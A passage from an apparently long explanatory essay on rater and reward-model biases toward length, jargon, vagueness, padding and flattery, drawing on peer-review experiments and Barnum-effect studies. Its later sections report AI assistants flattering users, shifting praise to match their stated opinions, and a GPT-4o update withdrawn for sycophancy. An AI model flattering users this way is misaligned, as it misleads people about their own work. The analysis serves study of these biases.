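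Prolific workers judged the pairs that differed in length or jargon, and they again favored these features less often than the reward models did. They chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs and the version with more jargon in 20.9%, compared with 60.1% and 47.5% for the reward models. For list formatting, the reward models preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and people did so about as often.

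### How much the raters agreed

The paper also reports an agreement rate for each feature. A 3–0 vote counts as 1 and a 2–1 vote as 2/3, and the researchers removed pairs that ended in a tie or a three-way split. Every remaining pair therefore has at least two matching votes, so the rate can't fall below 66.7%. Flattery's rate is 74.1%, only 7.4 percentage points above that minimum.

It helps to work out what random voting would produce. The calculations that follow are arithmetic from the published rates and don't appear in the paper. If three people toss coins between two answers, they agree unanimously a quarter of the time, and the expected rate is

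¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅔ = 75%.

If the three raters choose at random among the first answer, the second answer and a tie, there are 27 equally likely combinations of votes. In 14 of these, one answer gets at least two votes, and two of the 14 are unanimous. The expected agreement rate is then (2 + 12 × ⅔)/14, or about 71%. But this would leave only about 52 of 100 pairs, and the flattery study kept 85. Random voters would leave 85 pairs if they declared a tie about one time in ten, and their agreement rate would then be about 74%, almost exactly the rate for flattery.

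The number of unanimous votes can also be recovered from the published rates, which makes the comparison easier to see.

| Feature | Pairs kept | Agreement rate | Unanimous pairs | Unanimous pairs expected from random voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness (three researchers) | 98 | 85.7% | 56 | 24 |
| List formatting | 95 | 80.7% | 40 | 23 |
| Jargon | 91 | 77.3% | 29 | 21 |
| Flattery | 85 | 74.1% | 19 | 18 |
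| Length | 89 | 71.9% | 14 | 20 |

The researchers who judged vagueness clearly weren't choosing at random. Their agreement doesn't show that they weighed each pair on its merits, since three people who each picked the specific answer about 83% of the time, regardless of the question, would also be unanimous on about 56 pairs. But the experiment was meant to detect exactly this kind of shared preference for specific answers.

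Agreement between raters should be read together with how lopsided their choices were. In the length comparisons, the three raters were unanimous slightly less often than random voters would be, but the majority chose the shorter version in 59 pairs and the longer in 30, a split that chance would rarely produce. So raters did have a preference about length, even though they often disagreed over a particular pair. In the flattery comparisons, the choices split about evenly and agreement was no higher than chance, so both measures look random.

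### Indifferent, divided or unaware

The flattery result doesn't show that people can't see flattery. Raters may have noticed it and not cared, since nobody asked them to look for it. We would also expect an even split if some raters like a warm tone and others find it irritating.

The questions make a split especially likely because each one expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" GPT-4o made one version of the answer more agreeable by validating that opinion and echoing the user's language, and removed the validation and echoing from the other. A rater who loves modern art may have disliked the agreeable version for what it said about art, while a rater who shares the user's opinion may have liked it for that reason.

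The flattery was also mild, because the instructions to GPT-4o included "Make sure to not be over the top." It was addressed to an imaginary user rather than to the raters. People may react differently when an answer is addressed to them. In the experiments in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), users rated an assistant instructed to put accuracy before agreement as less respectful and less satisfying than the alternatives.

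With only 85 pairs and three votes on each, the study could easily have missed a modest preference. Unanimous votes on 19 pairs are compatible with raters leaning about 65 to 35 one way or the other on every pair. The written justifications could help show whether raters noticed the flattery. If many mentioned the fawning tone but disagreed about whether they liked it, they noticed it. If almost nobody mentioned it, it's more likely that they missed it, though people don't always write down what they notice.

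The near-random votes also make the miscalibration figure for flattery hard to interpret. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the flattery pairs. If that majority were random, any model, even one with perfect judgement, would be expected to disagree with it on about 50%. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) makes the general point about creative writing that when agreement is near chance, a majority vote is a "fragile artifact" of who happened to be asked.

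### What else differed between the vague and specific versions

Double rewriting removes side effects only if they don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, an assumption Reber and colleagues state. The instructions for vagueness seem to violate it. For the vague version, GPT-4o had to cover a wider range of topics and make the answer "broad in scope rather than deep in explanation of any single point". For the specific version, it had to pick the most relevant aspect and explain that in more depth, at about the same length. The instructions for length prohibited any other changes, but those for vagueness did not.

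The two versions therefore differ in breadth as well as vagueness. Breadth and vagueness usually occur together in answers of equal length, but they are separate faults. An answer can cover eight topics with one precise fact about each, or spend three paragraphs on one topic without saying anything that could be wrong. A reward model that gives higher scores for broad coverage would score the vague versions higher here even if vagueness itself had no effect on its scores.

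Formatting may matter too, since the vague answer about clarifying questions is a list of headings and the specific one is prose. Both people and reward models strongly favoured lists in the pairs that tested list formatting. If many of the vague answers looked like lists, the reward models' 61% could partly reflect a preference for lists. The researchers' preference for specific answers would then be more impressive, because they chose prose over a format that people usually like.

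The specific answers may also have contained errors, because GPT-4o had to add details that the vague answers lacked. The judges reported which answer they preferred, but not whether they had checked its details. Three experts in the field might catch an invented claim that a paid rater would miss.

A better experiment would vary breadth and precision separately. Researchers could write four versions of each answer (broad and vague, broad and precise, narrow and vague, narrow and precise), all in plain prose of the same length, and plant a false detail in some of the precise ones. If raters chose precise answers whether or not the details were true, that would show that they prefer specific text without checking it.

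### Ordinary raters and vague answers

No later study seems to have given ordinary raters matched vague and specific answers and asked which they preferred. The closest evidence comes from ratings of ordinary chatbot answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed 29,347 answers from 21 language models, rated by 1,396 people in late 2023. Before the conversations, participants had rated how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and helpfulness, and these two averaged close to 90 out of 100.

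The researchers compared answers to the same prompt and found that ratings were tied at least as closely to length, formatting and refusal language as to the text measures they had designed to capture the qualities people said they valued. Participants who gave factuality or another quality a higher priority didn't particularly reward answers that scored well on the matching text measure, but they tended to favour models that other participants had perceived as strong on that quality.

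This fits the idea that readers judge how informative an answer is by whatever is easy to see. A long list of broad headings might seem informative, which would put specific answers at a disadvantage. But the text measures were crude, so participants may have been responding to real information that the measures missed. The data are also correlational and include no pairs of answers that differ mainly in vagueness.

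In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026), people rated AI replies to toxic messages, some tailored to the context and some generic. The raters' relative judgements were very inconsistent, and most scores fell around the middle and upper part of the scale. But a generic reply can still state a clear, checkable fact, so these ratings don't show how people respond to vagueness either.

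The preference labels used to train the reward models offer further indirect evidence. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o mark which answers were vague in 2,500 of the labelled pairs, then measured how vagueness correlated with the labelled choices, which they treat as human. The correlation was much the same as in their own judgements of the matched pairs, which mostly favoured specific answers. If GPT-4o's marks are sound, the people behind the labels didn't reward vagueness much either. But GPT-4o's instructions didn't define vagueness, and in ordinary pairs a specific answer may win because it is also more accurate or more complete.

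### How a small tendency grows in a reward model

On the matched pairs, people's choices had a slight negative correlation with having more of a feature (−0.12, averaged over the five features), while a reward model's choices had a fairly strong positive one (+0.36). This difference is surprising because the reward model was trained on preference labels.

One explanation is that the reward model learned a shortcut. Jargon is the clearest example. In the training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, the label favoured that answer 54.4% of the time. In the matched pairs, where jargon was the main difference, people chose the answer with jargon only 20.9% of the time. The two sets involved different people and different questions, but the contrast makes sense if answers with jargon often come from a chatbot that knows the subject. People would then be rewarding the knowledge.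 Technical words are much easier for a reward model to detect than knowledge, so it may score answers higher for using them even when the knowledge is the same.

Vague answers could benefit in the same way. A broad answer with headings may often be more complete than a short one, and raters may pick it for that reason. A reward model that learned to score breadth and headings highly would then also give a high score to an answer that has both but says little. This could happen even if raters don't like vagueness. The study doesn't test this directly.

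Another part of the gap comes from how skew counts choices. If a reward model learned the 54.4% tendency exactly, jargon would add about 0.18 to an answer's reward under the Bradley–Terry formula. People with that tendency would choose jargon slightly more than half the time. But a reward model always gives the same answer the same reward, so if two versions were otherwise equal, the one with jargon would score higher every time, giving a skew of 100%.

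Real pairs always differ at least slightly in other ways. If those differences shift the reward gap by a standard deviation of 1, the version with jargon gets the higher reward in about 57% of pairs. If the standard deviation is 0.2, it does so in about 81%. The same bias in the reward model therefore produces a larger skew when pairs are more closely matched. This matters for developers who generate many answers and keep the one with the highest reward, because a tiny bonus can determine which one they keep when the answers are otherwise about equally good.

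Training a chatbot on the rewards can then amplify the tendency again, even when it starts small. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), participants chose between pairs of abstracts, one of which contained more of the words that learning from human feedback had probably made common in AI writing. They chose that version 52.4% of the time. If half of a chatbot's answers had such a trait and won comparisons at that rate, the formula in the first section implies that training at β = 10 would raise the share to about 72%.

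In the same experiment, participants chose the version with more of these words only 46.6% of the time when it included "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. The researchers suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off. They hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

How far training amplifies a trait also depends on how common it was to begin with. Shapira and colleagues show that when training pressure is weak, the change is roughly

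β × p(1 − p) × (difference in average reward),

where p is the share of answers that had the trait before training. With β = 1 and a reward difference of 0.2, a chatbot that is vague half the time becomes vague about 5 percentage points more often. One that is vague 5% of the time gains only about 1 point. A developer who starts with a chatbot that rarely gives vague answers is therefore partly protected from raters who like them, at least while the pressure is weak.

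AI judges can also show a human bias more strongly than people do. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4's choices with human labels that tended to favour longer answers. GPT-4 usually agreed with people when they had chosen the longer answer, but often picked the longer answer when they had chosen the shorter one. A developer who replaced the human raters with GPT-4 would have strengthened the bias before training a reward model.

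### Adding pairs in which the vague answer loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to fix the reward models with counterfactual data augmentation, which adds training examples showing the right choice when one feature is changed. They took pairs of answers from the original training data in which neither answer was vague, had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to be vague, and added the new pair to the training data with the same winner. They made 1,000 pairs for vagueness and 500 for flattery.

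The winner was already the better answer before the rewrite, so a single new pair doesn't prove that vagueness is bad. But vagueness appears only on the losing side in all 1,000 pairs, so training on the whole set pushes a reward model that had favored vague answers to stop favoring them. Kim, Oh and Lee use a similar approach in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* to train reward models to separate an answer's quality from its length.

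The table shows the change in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| List formatting | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
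| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Vagueness skew fell by 30 points, a large improvement, and even the cautious end of the interval is a drop of 16.5 points. If every changed choice went from the vague answer to the specific one, about 26 of the 30 points came from choices that newly agreed with the researchers' majority and about 4 from choices that newly disagreed with it. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. When the researchers trained on vagueness, length and jargon together, with 500 pairs for each, vagueness skew fell less, from about 61% to 38.5%.

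GPT-4o made the vague answers in the added pairs with the same rewriting instructions it had used for the test pairs. The reward models may therefore have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style of vagueness, which uses headings and covers many topics, and might still reward a vague paragraph from another writer. Testing them on vague answers written by people would show whether the improvement carries over. The study also tested only the reward models, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot trained with the repaired ones would give more specific answers.

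Shapira and colleagues propose a different fix for answers that agree with false beliefs. They leave the preference data unchanged and subtract a penalty from the reward for such answers, just large enough to stop training from making them more common. This requires a reliable way to detect them. A similar penalty for vagueness would need a reliable detector of vagueness, which is hard to build or test because people who label vague text often disagree on the labels.

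For flattery, the added pairs produced no clear change in either measure. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the slight rise in miscalibration to overcorrection, because the reward models already chose flattering answers a little less often than people did and the extra training widened the gap. When the human votes are close to random, they may not be the right target, so moving away from them doesn't necessarily make a reward model worse at judging flattery.

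## Expert judges and padded peer reviews

Most of the raters described so far were crowd workers, and researchers seldom knew exactly how much more information one text contained than another. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025), in *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, avoided both problems. They asked machine learning researchers to score reviews of scientific papers, after deliberately adding useless text to some of the reviews. People wrote the original reviews, but the task is close to rating an AI's comments on an essay, because in both cases the rater has a piece of work and must judge comments on it.

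### Ten reviews in two lengths

The trial took place at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference. The researchers chose ten submitted papers, picked one review of each at random and wrote a longer version of it by hand. The originals averaged 268 words, and the padded versions averaged 755.

The 458 evaluators had served at the conference but had not handled these papers. They included 124 meta-reviewers, who oversee the reviewing of many papers. Each evaluator received a paper close to their own field, with either the original or the padded version of its review, chosen at random. They scored the review from 1 to 7. Nobody told them that the experiment was about length.

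The researchers padded each review by announcing each part's heading at its start, repeating the summary in later parts, spelling out the reviewer's multiple-choice answers in full sentences and copying in the paper's own abstract. In an earlier version of the paper, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) reproduced two of the ten reviews in their original and padded forms. In one of them, the label "Training efficiency" became "The second con in my opinion is regarding the training efficiency". Near the end of the padded version, the reviewer declares fair confidence in the assessment and adds that "I have indicated so in the appropriate question in the review form".

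This padding is redundant rather than vague. A sentence copied from a paper's abstract fits hardly any other paper, so it passes the transfer test, but it adds nothing for an evaluator who already has the paper. The trial therefore tests whether experts discount repetition, and is only indirect evidence of how they judge vague text. The padding may also have made some reviews easier to read, since in one of the two published examples a dense paragraph of objections became several short ones.

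### Half a point for nothing

Padding raised the average score from 3.73 to 4.29. The researchers also report an effect size, τ, which they calculated by pairing every score for a padded review with every score for its original:

τ = (padded wins + ½ × ties) / (all pairs).

Suppose three evaluators give the original 3, 4 and 5, and three others give the padded version 4, 4 and 5. Of the nine possible pairs, the padded version wins four and ties three. Each tie counts as half a win, so τ = 5.5/9, or 0.61. In the trial, τ was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 0.69. If you picked one evaluator of each version at random, the padded review would score higher 64% of the time, again counting ties as half. If padding had no effect, that figure would be 50%.

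The interval accounts for chance in which evaluators took part but not in which ten reviews they saw, so the average effect across other reviews could differ by more than the interval suggests. Senior evaluators were not clearly less influenced by padding. Meta-reviewers added 0.39 points for it and ordinary reviewers added 0.58, but with only 124 meta-reviewers, that difference could easily be due to chance.

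We can't tell from the scores whether the evaluators missed the repetition or noticed it and didn't mind. Some may have skimmed, and others may have given credit for apparent effort. They were unpaid volunteers who knew their scores would have no consequences for the reviewers. The rating form may also have influenced them. One of its examples of a review deserving the lowest score, "a generic review that is applicable to any paper", is almost the transfer test, but the other, a "short and dismissive" review, associates a low score with being short.

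The result seems to conflict with the finding that crowd workers chose the longer of two chatbot answers only about a third of the time. The tasks differed in many ways, but it seems especially important that the crowd workers saw both versions together, whereas each expert saw only one. Anyone comparing a padded review with its original would see that the extra 500 words contained no new objection, but an expert who saw only the padded version had to notice the repetition without that comparison.

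A developer who collected scores one output at a time and turned them into preference labels could pass this bias on to a chatbot trained on them. The formula in the first section implies that, at a 64% win rate, training at β = 5 would raise the share of the chatbot's answers that are padded from 50% to about 95%. This is a worst case, since it assumes padding wins as often in every kind of text as it did in these reviews.

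### More "support" without any evidence

Evaluators also said how far they agreed with four statements about the review, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Criterion | What the form told evaluators to look for | Rise with padding | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Comments on soundness, presentation, contribution, strengths and weaknesses | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Constructiveness | Criticism that comes with suggestions, in a polite and unbiased tone | 0.37 | 0.60 |
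| Substantiation | Correct arguments based on the paper's content, and reasons for opinions | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Understanding | Comments that are detailed and specific to the paper | 0.25 | 0.57 |

Coverage scores rose the most, which is partly understandable. The original reviews gave marks for soundness, presentation and contribution only as numbers with one-word labels. The padded versions repeated those marks in sentences, which an evaluator working through the form could mistake for comments on each heading.

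The rise in substantiation is harder to justify, because the padding added no reasons for the reviews' judgements. Evaluators may have mistaken the details copied from the abstract for evidence, since they came from the paper. Or they may have formed a good overall impression and let it influence each answer, which psychologists call a halo effect. A halo effect would also explain why constructiveness rose even though the researchers had added no suggestions. Asking evaluators to mark the sentence that supports each judgement would help separate the two explanations, because evaluators who mistook the copied details for evidence would mark them.

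Scores for understanding, the criterion that mentions specific comments, rose least, and the evidence for that rise is the weakest of the four (p = 0.04). So the experts mostly didn't mistake extra words for specific comments. They gave the padded reviews more credit on other criteria, which still raised the overall score. A developer who collects only an overall score couldn't tell which criteria had raised it.

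### Authors and favourable verdicts

The trial was a small part of a larger study in which 7,740 people made 24,638 evaluations of ordinary, unpadded reviews. Many of the evaluators were authors scoring reviews of their own papers before the conference decided which papers to accept. Authors gave higher scores to reviews that recommended acceptance, while other evaluators showed no strong trend of that kind.

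Reviews that recommend acceptance might be better, so Goldberg and colleagues compared only closely matched reviews. Each pair had one review recommending acceptance and one recommending rejection, both of the same paper and scored by the same author. This removed differences between generous and harsh authors and between strong and weak papers. The longer review could be at most one and a half times as long as the shorter. As a proxy for true quality, the researchers used each review's average score from at least two people other than the authors, and the two averages had to be within a point of each other.

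In the 418 qualifying pairs, authors scored the favourable review an average of 1.41 points higher than the unfavourable one, two and a half times the effect of the padding. The favourable review scored higher 82% of the time, with ties split evenly. Authors also rated it 1.28 points higher on the five-point scale for how well supported it was, and about a point higher on each of the other three criteria.

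The control for quality is loose, but probably not enough to explain the result. If outsiders had rated the favourable review a full point higher in every pair, about 0.4 points would remain. Outsiders also showed little tendency to rate favourable reviews higher in general, so the true differences in quality should have mostly cancelled out.

A more serious objection is that authors can spot errors in a review that outsiders might miss. If a reviewer has misread the central proof, the author can tell at once and would be right to score the review low. But reviewers who recommend acceptance also misread papers, and authors have less reason to look for errors in a review that praises their work. Planting the same misreading in a favourable and an unfavourable review would show how much of the gap comes from knowledge and how much from bias.

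A favourable verdict may be deserved, but the result suggests that people judging feedback on their own work give a comment higher ratings when its conclusion is favourable, including for evidence. In a 1998 study, editors of a medical journal, who had no paper of their own at stake, showed no such leaning. They tended to give slightly lower ratings to reviewers who often recommended acceptance.

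### How much of a score reflects the review

Goldberg and colleagues measured agreement by counting how often two evaluators who had scored the same two reviews disagreed about which was better, leaving out ties. The evaluators disagreed 28% to 32% of the time, depending on the criterion. Random scores would give 50%. Reviewers of papers at the same conference in 2016 disagreed about 25% to 30% of the time by the same measure, so judging reviews seems to be about as hard as judging papers.

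If the experts' errors are independent, a disagreement rate of 30% corresponds to a respectable accuracy of about 82%. But the padding trial is a good reason to doubt that independence, because two experts who both overrate a long review will agree with each other.

The researchers also split each score into three parts:

score = quality of the review + leniency of the evaluator + everything else.

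They estimated how much each part of a score varied. For outside experts, leniency varied 0.44 times as much as quality, and the remainder 1.47 times as much. These ratios imply that quality makes up 1/(1 + 0.44 + 1.47), or about a third, of the variation in a single score. Averaging five experts' scores would raise that to about 72%. Leniency varied nearly twice as much among authors as it did within the other groups.

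These estimates make the half-point gain from padding look larger. The model's estimated standard deviation of quality is 0.76 points, so a gain of 0.56 would lift an average review above roughly 77% of the others. "Quality" here means whatever evaluators respond to in common, which may include length.

### Flaws planted in a fictitious manuscript

A stricter test needs a measure of the review that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it. In *Reliability of Editors' Subjective Quality Ratings of Peer Reviews of Manuscripts* (1998), Callaham, Baxt and colleagues invented a manuscript with deliberate flaws and sent it to the journal's reviewers, so they could count how many of the flaws each of 124 reviewers reported.

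They compared these counts with ratings the journal's editors had given the same people's ordinary reviews. Over three and a half years, editors had rated 4,161 reviews by 395 reviewers on a five-point scale. A reviewer's average rating correlated at 0.53 with the number of planted flaws they found. Highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones.

So expert ratings can reflect substance. In *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (2007), Callaham and Tercier later described how editors at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* rated reviews. The journal had formally defined six components of a good review, and editors combined their assessments of all six into a single score. Most raters of AI outputs receive less guidance than that on what to look for, though nobody tested whether the guidance explained why the editors' ratings tracked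 the flaws.

It is also easy to read too much into the correlation, because it relates reviewers' average ratings on other reviews to the number of flaws they found in the test manuscript. Nobody correlated the flaw counts with ratings of the test reviews themselves. An average is much more informative than a single rating, because only 20% of the variation in individual ratings came from differences between reviewers. Even with averages, a correlation of 0.53 leaves more than 70% of the variation in flaws found unexplained.

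A reviewer who finds twice as many flaws as a poor reviewer may still miss most of them. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites a study in which 68% of reviewers of a fictitious manuscript failed to realise that the results didn't support its conclusions. In another study, reviewers found an average of three of the nine major errors planted.

The two experiments are compatible. In ordinary reviews, someone who finds more flaws usually has more to write, so editors who partly rewarded length would still have favoured the better reviewers. Goldberg and colleagues deliberately removed that link by adding words without adding findings. You could test whether editors respond to the findings or to the words by padding the reviews that missed the flaws and checking whether editors then rated them above the reviews that caught the flaws.

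### When length is a fair cue

One could therefore defend the experts in the padding trial. If longer reviews are usually better, a busy evaluator who relies on length will be right more often than not, and the trial misled the experts with unnatural examples. Maddi and Miotti provide some evidence for this in *On the peer review reports* (2023). They found that published articles with longer review reports went on to receive more citations, though they warn that their sample may not be representative. Citations are also a rough measure of an article's quality, and an even rougher measure of the quality of its reviews, since an ambitious article may attract both long reviews and many citations.

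Length is probably a fair cue when people write every word themselves, because few will write 750 words about a paper they haven't read. But a cue is most useful when checking is difficult, and the evaluators had the full review in front of them. They could read it to check whether its judgements were well supported, and repetition is easy to spot.

Length also fails as a cue once writers can easily pad their reviews. Suppose there are 50 careful reviews and 50 careless ones, and 35 of the careful reviews and 15 of the careless ones are long. Then 70% of the long reviews are careful. If every careless reviewer uses a language model to pad, there are 85 long reviews, of which only 35, or about 41%, are careful, and all 15 short reviews are careful. An evaluator who still trusted length would be wrong more often than right.

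Goldberg and colleagues raise the same concern about an experiment led by Weixin Liang, in which authors rated GPT-4's reviews of their papers as more helpful than some human reviews. If the AI reviews contained more filler, length bias could have produced part of that result. A more favourable tone could have had the same effect, since the authors were judging reviews of their own work. Anyone comparing human and AI feedback should at least report how long and how positive each is.

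### Scoring the support for each claim

Judging a review claim by claim should make padding matter less, because repeating a summary doesn't support any of the claims. Mori, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *WarrantScore*, built an automatic measure that works this way. Language models find each claim in a review and the evidence offered for it, then write out the assumption that connects the two, which the philosopher Stephen Toulmin called the warrant. In one of their examples, a reviewer rejects a paper because many studies have already examined its topic. The warrant is that papers on well-studied topics should be rejected, which isn't very convincing.

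Another language model grades the plausibility of each warrant at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Claims without evidence get 0. The average over all claims is the warrant rate, and the full score is

WarrantScore = warrant rate × number of words in the review.

Padding can still raise a review's score because the formula multiplies the warrant rate by the word count, which the researchers took from an earlier measure. If a review makes four claims that receive 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, its warrant rate is 0.5. At 300 words it scores 150, and at 600 words it scores 300, even if the second 300 words repeat the first.

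Mori and colleagues tested the effect of padding on 1,000 conference reviews. They had a language model summarise each review and added the summary to the end, which raised the average length from 337 words to 572. The average WarrantScore rose almost in proportion, from 105 to 175, while the warrant rate rose only from 0.26 to 0.27. They count the change in warrant rate as not significant because its p-value of 0.02 missed their 1% threshold. That doesn't prove the rate was unchanged, but a difference of 0.01 is too small to matter much. A developer who wants protection against padding should therefore use the warrant rate instead of the WarrantScore.

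Resisting padding is useful only if the measure also separates good reviews from bad ones, and the warrant rate does this weakly. Reviews that an AI judge had labelled sufficient averaged 0.28 and those labelled deficient averaged 0.23, a gap of 0.18 standard deviations. Under the bell-curve assumptions behind d′, someone using the warrant rate to pick the better review from a pair with one of each would be right about 55% of the time.

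A high correlation with human ratings is doubtful evidence that a measure is good. On 50 reviews that people had rated for how well supported they were, the correlation with those ratings was 0.69 for the warrant rate, 0.68 for random grades and 0.77 for word count. On a larger set of 509 reviews, the correlations were 0.18, 0.09 and 0.33 respectively. If human raters reward padding, a measure that favors padding will correlate better with their ratings than one that doesn't.

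The system also gives a claim full marks when it fails three times to write an acceptable warrant, so evidence with no sensible connection to a claim can count as perfect support. No step checks whether the evidence is true. A reviewer who rejected a paper over an error in a table that doesn't exist could earn a high warrant rate, because such an error, if real, would be a good reason for rejection.

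## When the praise is addressed to the rater

The authors who scored reviews of their own papers gave favourable reviews much higher marks than unfavourable ones. Many people who rate chatbots are in a similar position, because the chatbot is commenting on their own essay, quarrel or opinion. They can usually find a memory that fits a vague remark, and they generally prefer good news. They also seldom see what the chatbot told anyone else, so the transfer test is hard for them to apply. However, they know better than an outsider what they did and what they meant.

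### One sketch for thirty-nine students

Psychologists studied this problem long before chatbots existed. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) describes a trick he played on his introductory psychology class. He gave 39 students a questionnaire about the hobbies, reading and secret hopes of their ideal person. A week later, each student received a typed personality sketch with their name on it.

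All the sketches were identical. They contained 13 statements, mostly from a newsstand astrology book, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" and "Security is one of your major goals in life". The students rated, from 0 to 5, how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics. The ratings averaged 4.26, and 34 of the 39 students gave it a 4 or a 5.

The students then marked each of the 13 statements as true, false or uncertain, and on average accepted 10.2. Sixteen had given the sketch a perfect 5, but only two accepted every statement, so at least 14 had given full marks to a description they couldn't fully confirm a minute later. Forer concluded that overall ratings mislead more than ratings of individual statements.

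The students weren't necessarily wrong about themselves. Nearly everyone is self-critical at times, and 38 of the 39 accepted that statement. Only 12 accepted that some of their aspirations were unrealistic, so they weren't agreeing with everything either. Their mistake was to treat the sketch's truth as evidence that the questionnaire worked. How much evidence a "yes" provides depends on a ratio:

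(chance of a yes if the test works) / (chance of a yes if the test is worthless).

Judging by this class, about 97% of people will say yes when a worthless test tells them they are self-critical. Even if a working test got a yes 99% of the time, that would make a yes only 1.02 times as likely as with the worthless test, so a yes would be almost no evidence that the test works. If a statement fits one person in twenty, and a working test gets a yes 90% of the time and a worthless one 5%, a yes is 18 times as likely with the working test. The same reasoning applies to a writer who agrees that their essay "could develop its argument further". The comment is probably right, but the writer's agreement doesn't show that the commenter read the essay.

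Forer had used a quiz as an excuse to seat the students two places apart, so that nobody could see a neighbour's sketch. Afterwards he read out the first statement and asked who had something similar. Every hand went up and the class burst out laughing. The students needed only one comparison to see that the sketch was generic.

Three weeks later he asked 32 of the students to write down their ratings from memory. Eight of the 16 who had given the sketch a 5 remembered a lower score, and nobody remembered a higher one. Surveys that ask people whether flattery has fooled them may therefore underestimate how often it has.

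No students in the demonstration received a sketch written specifically for them. The results show that generic text can earn very high marks, but not that it earns higher marks than specific text.

### Favourable wording and the words "for you"

Later researchers named this tendency the Barnum effect, after the circus owner P. T. Barnum, and some added the comparison with real feedback that earlier work lacked. Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, review a 1984 experiment by Harris and Greene, whose participants rated generic sketches as more accurate but less individual than feedback based on their own results from a real personality test. Both judgements are reasonable, because a description with fewer specific claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

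People were much worse at recognising generic text when nobody asked whether it was generic. In a 1972 experiment by Snyder and Larson, participants who were told that a general sketch was specifically for them rated it as more accurate than those who were told it was generally true of people. Most later studies found the same effect, although two found no clear difference. In other experiments, people rated "their" sketch as truer of themselves than of people in general. But when Greene asked participants in 1977 whether the sketch described them as unique individuals, they said it would fit their classmates equally well. Dickson and Kelly suggest that people may separate accuracy from uniqueness only when a question prompts them to.

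People also tend to accept descriptions of themselves more readily when the wording is favourable. In a 1955 study by Sundberg, the most widely accepted sketches had five favourable statements for every unfavourable one, while the least accepted had two. Later experiments that deliberately varied the wording mostly found the same preference. But changing "you are usually kind" to "you are usually cruel" also makes the sentence true of fewer people, so participants may have been rejecting false statements as well as unpleasant ones.

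Dickson and Kelly also describe a risk for clinicians that closely resembles the risk of training on preference labels. Some studies suggest that clients praise vague, general interpretations more than accurate and specific ones. A psychologist who learned from that praise would gradually write worse reports while clients said the reports were getting better.

Lee (2024), in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, tested a similar effect on 238 participants, who answered questionnaires about astrology and personality and played a simulated investment game. They then read fictitious predictions about their future investing, supposedly from AI, astrology or personality psychology. Half received favourable predictions and half unfavourable ones, and people rated the favourable ones as more valid, reliable, useful and personalised. The higher score for personalisation matters most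 here, because none of the predictions were really personal. People with a more analytical thinking style were not clearly more sceptical.

### Praise that follows the user's opinion

Forer had to choose statements that would suit everybody. A chatbot often has more information, because users say in their prompts what they think of their own work. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked the AI assistants of the time to comment on a piece of writing, with or without a remark from the user about liking or disliking it. The feedback became more positive when the user said they liked the piece and more negative when they said they disliked it. Since the piece itself hadn't changed, this shift is good evidence of flattery.

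The researchers also asked people and reward models to choose between a correct answer and a convincingly written one that agreed with the user's mistake. Both the people and the models sometimes chose the answer that agreed with the user.

The assistants in that study are long out of date, but Naveed and Fain repeated the feedback test on GPT-5.4-mini. In each comparison, GPT-4o judged which of two comments on the same argument, poem or piece of mathematical work was more positive. One comment was written after the user's remark and the other without it. The table gives the percentage of comparisons, excluding ties, in which the comment written after the remark was judged more positive. If the remark made no difference, the figure would be about 50%.

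| What the user said about the work | Standard model | Model instructed to put accuracy before agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Really likes it | 94.7% | 65.2% |
| Wrote it | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| Did not write it | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| Really dislikes it | 2.2% | 7.1% |

A user who tells the standard model that they like their poem can therefore learn very little from its praise. Instructing the model to be accurate helped when users said they liked the work or that it was theirs, but hardly at all when they said they disliked it. These percentages measure how often the tone changed but not by how much, so some differences may be slight.

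User ratings can push a chatbot toward flattery on a large scale. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then its main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people too much. In the post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a second post, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, it explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this reward had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

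Before the release, a small number of users had tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The experts had noticed something that didn't show up in the approval figures, though they couldn't say exactly what. OpenAI had made several changes at once, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up ratings.

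### Approval and disapproval of what people had done

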